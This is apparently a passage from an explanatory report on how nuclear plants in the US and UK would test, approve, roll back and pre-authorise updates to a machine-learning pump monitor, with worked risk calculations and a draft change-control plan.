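Staff sign the package only after the shadow trial, and it should contain exactly what they tested. After installing it, they rerun the saved test cases and send known signals through the whole chain, much as the NRC required for sensor monitoring in 2000. This can reveal a wrong scaling factor between the sensor and the model, which a test of the model file alone would miss.

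The plant should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the new version. For the pump monitor, the triggers could be one confirmed missed fault, more than three false alarms in a week, or a file fingerprint that doesn't match. A named person on each shift should be able to withdraw it without waiting for the developers.

Rolling back a learned model is harder than rolling back ordinary software, because the plant may have changed since the old version last worked. If staff restored the old pump model by itself, the recalibrated flow sensor would set off the same false alarms as before. The rollback package therefore has to include the 480/500 conversion, and staff have to test the model and conversion together. If technicians had replaced the whole pump, no simple conversion would make the old model suitable. The old model would also be unsuitable if the plant had retrained it because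 of poisoned data, since restoring the old version would restore the poisoning. In those cases staff should switch the monitor off and rely on the fixed alarms and inspections until another version has passed testing.

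## Getting a changed model approved

A new version of the pump model that has passed its tests still needs permission to go into service. People often call this re-certification, but US nuclear rules don't provide a single certificate for plant software. Instead, different people decide different questions:

| Decision | Who makes it | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering approval | Plant engineers | Does the new version work, and does it suit the pump as it is now? |
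| Cybersecurity review | Plant security staff | Does the change give an attacker a new way in or weaken a protection? |
| Review under 10 CFR 50.59 | Plant licensing engineers | Can the plant make this change without asking the NRC? |
| Review under 10 CFR 50.54(p) | Plant security and licensing staff | Does the approved security plan have to change, and would it then protect less well? |
| Licence amendment | The NRC | Is the change acceptable? |

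The plant should make the first two decisions for every new version. For a monitor that only gives advice, the next two usually take little time, and few updates would reach the NRC.

### When a plant needs the NRC's approval

Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant can change its equipment and procedures by itself unless the change would undermine the safety analysis behind its licence. That analysis is in the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and calculates what would happen in an accident. Most plants follow NEI 96-07, an industry guide that the NRC has endorsed. The review has four steps:

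1. Applicability. Staff check whether a more specific rule governs the change, as one does for security plans. A change to the technical specifications, the operating limits attached to the licence, always needs an amendment.
2. Screening. Staff ask whether the change could adversely affect a function that the safety analysis report describes, or the way the plant performs or controls it. Even a small adverse effect takes the change to the next step. If there is none, they record why and stop.
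3. Evaluation. Staff answer eight questions. Four ask whether accidents or equipment malfunctions would become more than minimally more likely, or their consequences more than minimally worse. The others ask about a new type of accident, a malfunction with a new result, a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, and a departure from the report's methods of calculation.
4. Amendment. If any answer is yes, the plant must apply for a licence amendment or give up the change.

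The plant sends the NRC a summary of its evaluations at least every two years, but the summary doesn't have to include changes that the plant screened out. Unless someone at the NRC inspects the screening record, the agency may never find out that the plant retrained a model.

The third step is awkward for software. Engineers can often estimate how likely a valve is to stick from the records of similar valves, but a software error is a design mistake that causes a failure only when particular inputs occur. If several redundant channels run the same program, one mistake can disable them all. The NRC's 2018 guidance on digital changes therefore allows a qualitative judgement that such a failure is sufficiently unlikely, based on the system's design features, the quality of its development and its operating experience. Appendix D of NEI 96-07, which the NRC endorsed in 2020 with some clarifications,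 builds on this approach.

Engineers wrote this guidance for ordinary software, and only part of it suits a learned model. Hand-coded limits on the model's output are a good design feature, and a complete training record is evidence of quality. Operating experience is harder to use because it comes from the old version of the model.

In June 2026 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.261, which endorses an alternative to the 50.59 criteria for some newer plants whose licences rely more on calculated risk. To use it, a plant must still request an exemption and propose licence conditions (Federal Register, 2026). TerraPower's Wyoming reactor uses the licensing method that the guide was written for, so it could be an early user.

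### Changes to the security plan

The cybersecurity review covers the component, while 10 CFR 50.54(p) governs changes to the NRC-approved plan. A plant needs a licence amendment for any change that would make the plan less effective. It can make other changes without prior approval, but must send the NRC a description within two months.

Retraining the pump model shouldn't normally affect the plan. If the plan allows software onto the protected network only on scanned media, a new model that arrives that way complies, however different its parameters are. But if the supplier wanted to send new versions over a permanent connection, the plant would have to change the plan, probably in a way that weakened it. The delivery route could then need the NRC's approval even if the model didn't.

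### Three changes to the pump model

The table applies the US route to three changes. It assumes that the monitor initially only gives advice, that the pump isn't safety-related and that the safety analysis report doesn't mention the monitor.

| Change | Likely answer | Facts that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| A new alarm threshold | Engineering approval; screens out of 50.59 | The alarm triggers an automatic action, or the plant uses the monitor as evidence that a safety pump works |
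| Retraining on another year of data | Full testing and a security review of the data; screens out of 50.59 | The new version needs a new sensor connection, another supplier's base model or a different delivery route |
| Authority to postpone inspections | Probably needs a 50.59 evaluation, and perhaps an amendment | The length of the delay, the share of faults the model misses, and whether an engineer approves each delay |

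The size of a software change is a poor guide to the approval it needs. Retraining may change all 1,660 parameters of a small pump model and still screen out, because the fixed alarms and inspections protect the pump as before. Allowing the same model to postpone inspections may need more approval, even if its parameters stay the same, because its mistakes can then lead to pump damage.

A calculation shows how much the details matter. NEI 96-07 treats a calculated increase of up to 10% in the frequency of an accident as minimal. Suppose the plant loses feedwater once every ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year, so the limit is an extra 0.01 times a year. Suppose also that the pump develops a fault once every two years, the model misses 5% of faults, and a missed fault destroys the pump after five months.

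With inspections every three months, technicians find every fault in time. If the model can extend the interval to six months, a fault that starts in the first month destroys the pump before the next inspection. This happens to one missed fault in six, so the extra pump failures are

0.5 × 0.05 × 1/6 ≈ 0.004 a year.

If every pump failure causes a loss of feedwater and the fixed alarms don't help, the results are:

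| Faults missed | Longest interval | Extra losses of feedwater a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 months | 0.004 | 4% |
| 5% | 9 months | 0.011 | 11% |
| 30% | 6 months | 0.025 | 25% |

The first case passes this test and the other two fail. This is a problem because the licensing conclusion depends on the miss rate, which is very hard to check in service at a plant with so few faults. Having an engineer review each postponement improves the case only if the engineer uses other evidence, such as a vibration measurement.

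If the pump were safety-related, its periodic tests would fall under a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.55a, and the plant would generally need the NRC's permission to replace them. The NRC is preparing for applications that use monitoring to meet its requirements, and is paying particular attention to these tests. An NRC manager said the agency may also look at cybersecurity. The NRC's summary of its May 2026 meeting includes a discussion of the agency's authority over the monitoring of equipment that isn't safety-related. At the same meeting, TerraPower described monitoring its valves continuously and having maintenance engineers decide from the data when to do the work, an arrangement the pump's owner could also use.

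### Modification control in the UK

Licence Condition 22, one of the standard licence conditions for UK plants, requires an operator to control any modification that may affect safety and to classify modifications by their safety significance. The operator justifies each change in a safety case, and more significant changes need more evidence and more independent review. The operator's nuclear safety committee considers the most significant changes, and ONR can require the operator to get ONR's agreement before going ahead.

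UK operators typically classify a modification by what could happen if they conceived or executed it badly. This works well for retraining, where the main worry is an update that looks right but isn't. Under the US screening question, engineers might assume a retrained monitor works as intended and therefore conclude that it has no adverse effect.

In the UK, changing the advisory monitor's threshold would probably fall in the lowest category. Retraining it might fall in the same category but need much more test evidence. Letting it postpone inspections would fall in a higher category, and the operator would also have to consider its maintenance schedule, which is covered by a separate licence condition. The level of review depends heavily on the operator's own classification, so an operator that underestimates the consequences of a bad update will also review it too lightly, although ONR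 can inspect the arrangements and step in.

### The mock review at METL

Neither country's procedure specifies what a reviewer should ask about a learned model. The mock review of a monitor for the sodium purification system at METL was an attempt to identify those questions. According to Vilim and colleagues, Argonne National Laboratory prepared the application, Sandia National Laboratories developed the evaluation framework, and NRC staff took part.

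The purification system removes impurities with a cold trap, a vessel that cools the sodium until they crystallise. Engineers calibrated a physics-based model of the system on training data and estimated the uncertainty of its sensors and predictions. The monitor compares the model's predictions with live measurements and uses the differences to rank possible faults by probability. It is therefore easier to inspect than a neural network, and probably easier to review.

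The evaluation had two steps. The first was to check whether the application was ready for review, by rating it in five areas. Level 1 means that the applicant hasn't addressed the area. The other levels are roughly as follows:

| Area | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Tested on a broad benchmark | Tested on the specific task | Tested with the end user, with strong estimates of uncertainty |
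| Bias and robustness | Some consideration | Significant consideration, explained to the user | Continuous testing |
| Transparency | Users have a rough idea of how it works | A useful idea | An accurate idea |
| Safety and security | Known weaknesses, basic safeguards | Measured weaknesses, broad safeguards | Confidential, with high confidence in its integrity |
| Usability | Basic | Intuitive and well targeted | Adapts to the user and task |

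The pump monitor would need level 3 for performance at least, since a good score on a general benchmark says little about one pump.

In the second step, reviewers evaluated the safety of the whole system. They asked for more information, including how the developers had divided the data, how accuracy varied with each input, and what happened after a faulty sensor was removed. But most of the questions Vilim and colleagues list concern deployment and operation: what performance is good enough, how to check the uncertainty estimates, how to decide that a sensor is faulty, and how to combine the monitor with normal maintenance procedures.

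Reviewers also asked how to set prior probabilities, which are the chances of each fault before the monitor sees any evidence. These can matter as much as the model. Suppose a set of readings is 20 times as likely with a worn bearing as with a healthy one. If 1% of bearings are worn to begin with, the probability of wear after seeing the readings is

0.01 × 20 / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99) ≈ 17%.

With a starting probability of 5%, it is 51%. An engineer could change the starting probability, without retraining anything, and the same result would prompt an inspection instead of a note in a log. The starting probability therefore needs the same control as an alarm threshold.

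Vilim and colleagues ask when to recalibrate but offer no general rule. For the pump monitor, a large change in the inputs should trigger a review, as major work on the pump does. Growing residuals should also trigger one when an inspection finds the pump healthy.

The main lesson was that applicants do better if they know the evaluation criteria beforehand, so the five areas could serve as a checklist. Developers should also think about deployment during research, because the most accurate model may not produce the safest system. The required accuracy should be derived from the model's effect on safety, but the method for doing so remains future work. Vilim and colleagues expected to publish their report in early 2026, but the NRC's programme for a symposium on 12 March lists them as presenting a draft, and the agency doesn't appear to have published a final version since.

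### Deciding how much scrutiny a model needs

A full review of this kind would be excessive for many monitors. In February 2026 the NRC published a report on a graded approach, which Iyengar summarised that May. It uses four factors to decide how closely to examine condition monitoring:

- how much the monitored equipment matters, in four categories that combine its safety classification with its importance to risk;
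- what the monitoring does: describe the equipment's condition, diagnose a fault or predict one;
- what a failure of the monitoring would lead to, such as an incorrect action;
- whether the technology is proven or novel.

The advisory pump monitor diagnoses faults, and its errors at worst waste an inspection or lose an early warning. If it is allowed to postpone inspections, it has to predict that the pump will last until the next one, and an error can destroy the pump. Two of the four factors therefore change, although the equipment and technology stay the same.

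None of the factors covers how often the model will change. Two monitors could get the same rating even if one stays locked for five years and the other is retrained every month. A plant using this approach should probably add the frequency and size of updates as a fifth factor.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) examined a similar use of AI in RegLab, a project in which regulators, operators and suppliers work through a hypothetical scenario together. About 30 people met in Toronto in October 2025, according to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. They considered an AI system that detects anomalies in live plant data, along with a mock case for its safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection.

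NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* says the project's participants concluded that explaining the AI's output isn't enough where the safety consequences are high. It puts more weight on defence in depth, meaning several independent protections, and on well-governed, representative data. This seems right for a changed model, because a new version can explain every answer clearly and still be wrong. A technician's inspection is one protection that doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

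The group also considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers, such as a physics model or fixed rules to corroborate the AI. They also suggested tight boundaries to keep an AI system from operating outside the conditions in its training data. For example, the pump monitor could show "no assessment" at power levels below the lowest in that data.

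RegLab's report recommends that working groups develop the missing guidance, including standards for verifying and validating AI. The report is not a regulation, but regulators or their technical organisations from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the UK and the US support the project, so its ideas could influence later rules.

### Approving updates in advance

All these procedures assume that somebody reviews each change after it has been designed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an alternative for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without another application.

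The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts. The first describes the specific changes. The second is a protocol that covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass criteria, and how updates reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The device must keep its intended use, and a change outside the plan generally falls under the ordinary rules. For example, a plan for software that finds tumours in scans might allow the company to retrain it on images from more types of scanner, but not to make it recommend treatment.

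US nuclear plants already do something similar with fuel. Some operating limits change with every new load of fuel, and plants once needed a licence amendment to update them. Since 1988 the NRC has let plants move these limits to a separate report and recalculate them each cycle, provided they use methods the agency has already approved. The comparison is imperfect because engineers understand the physics in those methods much better than the inner workings of a neural network.

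The NRC included a wider version in its July 2026 proposal to overhaul reactor licensing. One of two proposed changes to 10 CFR 50.59 would let plants change some calculation methods in their safety analysis reports without prior approval if they use an NRC-approved programme for verification, validation and estimating uncertainty. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency would review the process that makes a model credible instead of each model. This could help a plant that uses a learned model in its safety calculations, but it wouldn't directly cover the pump monitor, which isn't part of those calculations.

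The other change would let plants use calculated risks, such as the frequency of core damage, to show that an increase is minimal. Suppose one loss of feedwater in 100,000 leads to core damage. The worst case in the earlier table, an extra 0.025 losses a year, would then add 0.025 / 100,000, or one in four million, to the yearly chance of core damage. The NRC's existing guidance on risk treats an increase below one in a million as very small. A change that fails the 10% test might therefore pass the new one, although plants would also have to consider safety margins and defence in depth.

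The two changes may not be in force yet. The comment period ended on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gave December as the expected date for the final rule, but the NRC's chairman had told POWER that the commissioners might not review it until early 2027.

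### A change plan for the pump model

The owner of the advisory pump monitor doesn't need to wait for this rule. If the monitor screens out of 50.59, the plant can approve a plan internally, after one safety screening and one security review that cover the whole class of updates. A draft might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Draft |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining with the same 40 inputs and the same network structure, at most once a quarter; an alarm threshold between 0.95 and 1.05; an input filter that can only produce "no assessment" |
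| Changes outside the plan | New inputs, connections, suppliers or outputs; any authority to delay an inspection |
| Data | Only readings that staff have matched with calibration and maintenance records; nothing from an unexplained shift |
| Tests | Every step of the retraining procedure, including protected test data, a replica and shadow running |
| Limits | No more than 6% of 1,000 independent fault cases missed; no new missed fault that the alarms and inspections would also miss; no more than one false alarm a week in the shadow trial |
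| Approval | One engineer and one security specialist, neither of whom trained the model, sign each version |
| Rollback | Withdraw the version after one confirmed missed fault, more than three false alarms in a week or a fingerprint mismatch; restore a compatible older version within an hour, or use the fallback |
| Expiry | A full review after four updates or two years, whichever comes first |

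The most important line in the plan is the ban on delaying inspections, because it keeps the consequences of a bad update small even if the tests miss the problem. If the plant classifies the monitor as a critical digital asset, security staff still have to evaluate each change before installation, but the plan can list what they should check.

### Arguments for and against advance approval

The main argument for a plan is speed. The NRC has traditionally aimed to finish most licence amendment reviews within a year. If each annual retraining needed an amendment, the retrained model could be out of date by the time the plant installed it. An attacker may also find a weakness in the model while the plant waits for approval to correct it.

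A plan shortens approval but not shadow running, so it saves a smaller share of the total time. If approval takes 60 days without a plan and five days with one, and shadow running takes 90 days either way, the total falls from 150 days to 95. The plan should exempt the input filter from shadow running, because the filter is the quickest security fix and staff could test it on saved data and install it within days.

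Engineers also benefit from choosing the limits before they see any results. A team that has spent three months on a new version will be tempted to excuse a narrow failure, which is harder to do when the limit was set in last year's plan.

Many small changes can add up. Suppose each update raises the share of missed faults by half a percentage point, starting from 5%. With 1,000 independent fault cases, the random error in that share is about 0.7 points, so a comparison with the previous version could easily overlook each increase. After ten updates the model would miss 10% of faults. The draft plan therefore sets a fixed limit of 6% for all versions and expires after four updates. The plant also has to replace some of the protected test cases at each update, or the developers will gradually learn to pass them.

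A harder objection is that the plan's bounds are weak. The plan can limit the inputs, the network's structure and the test scores, but none of these limits how the network responds to a combination of readings that nobody tested. The draft also limits what the model can affect, which answers the objection for a monitor that only gives advice, but not for one that can postpone inspections. Updates to a monitor that can postpone inspections should get individual review, at least until someone finds a better way to bound the model.

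The comparison with medicine also has limits. A widely used device may analyse thousands of scans a month, and doctors can later find out which results were wrong, so its manufacturer may discover a bad update within weeks. The pump has so few faults that a bad version of the model could spend its whole service life without encountering the kind it would miss. This is a good reason for the plan to rely more on test cases and inspections than on a clean service record.

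Finally, an attacker could exploit the plan, because staff who expect a new version every quarter and have already agreed to the conditions may give a poisoned version less attention than they would give an unusual change. The two signatures and the checks on the data reduce this risk if the people signing look at the evidence. The plant could test whether they do by occasionally submitting a deliberately flawed version, on the replica only, and checking whether the reviewers reject it.
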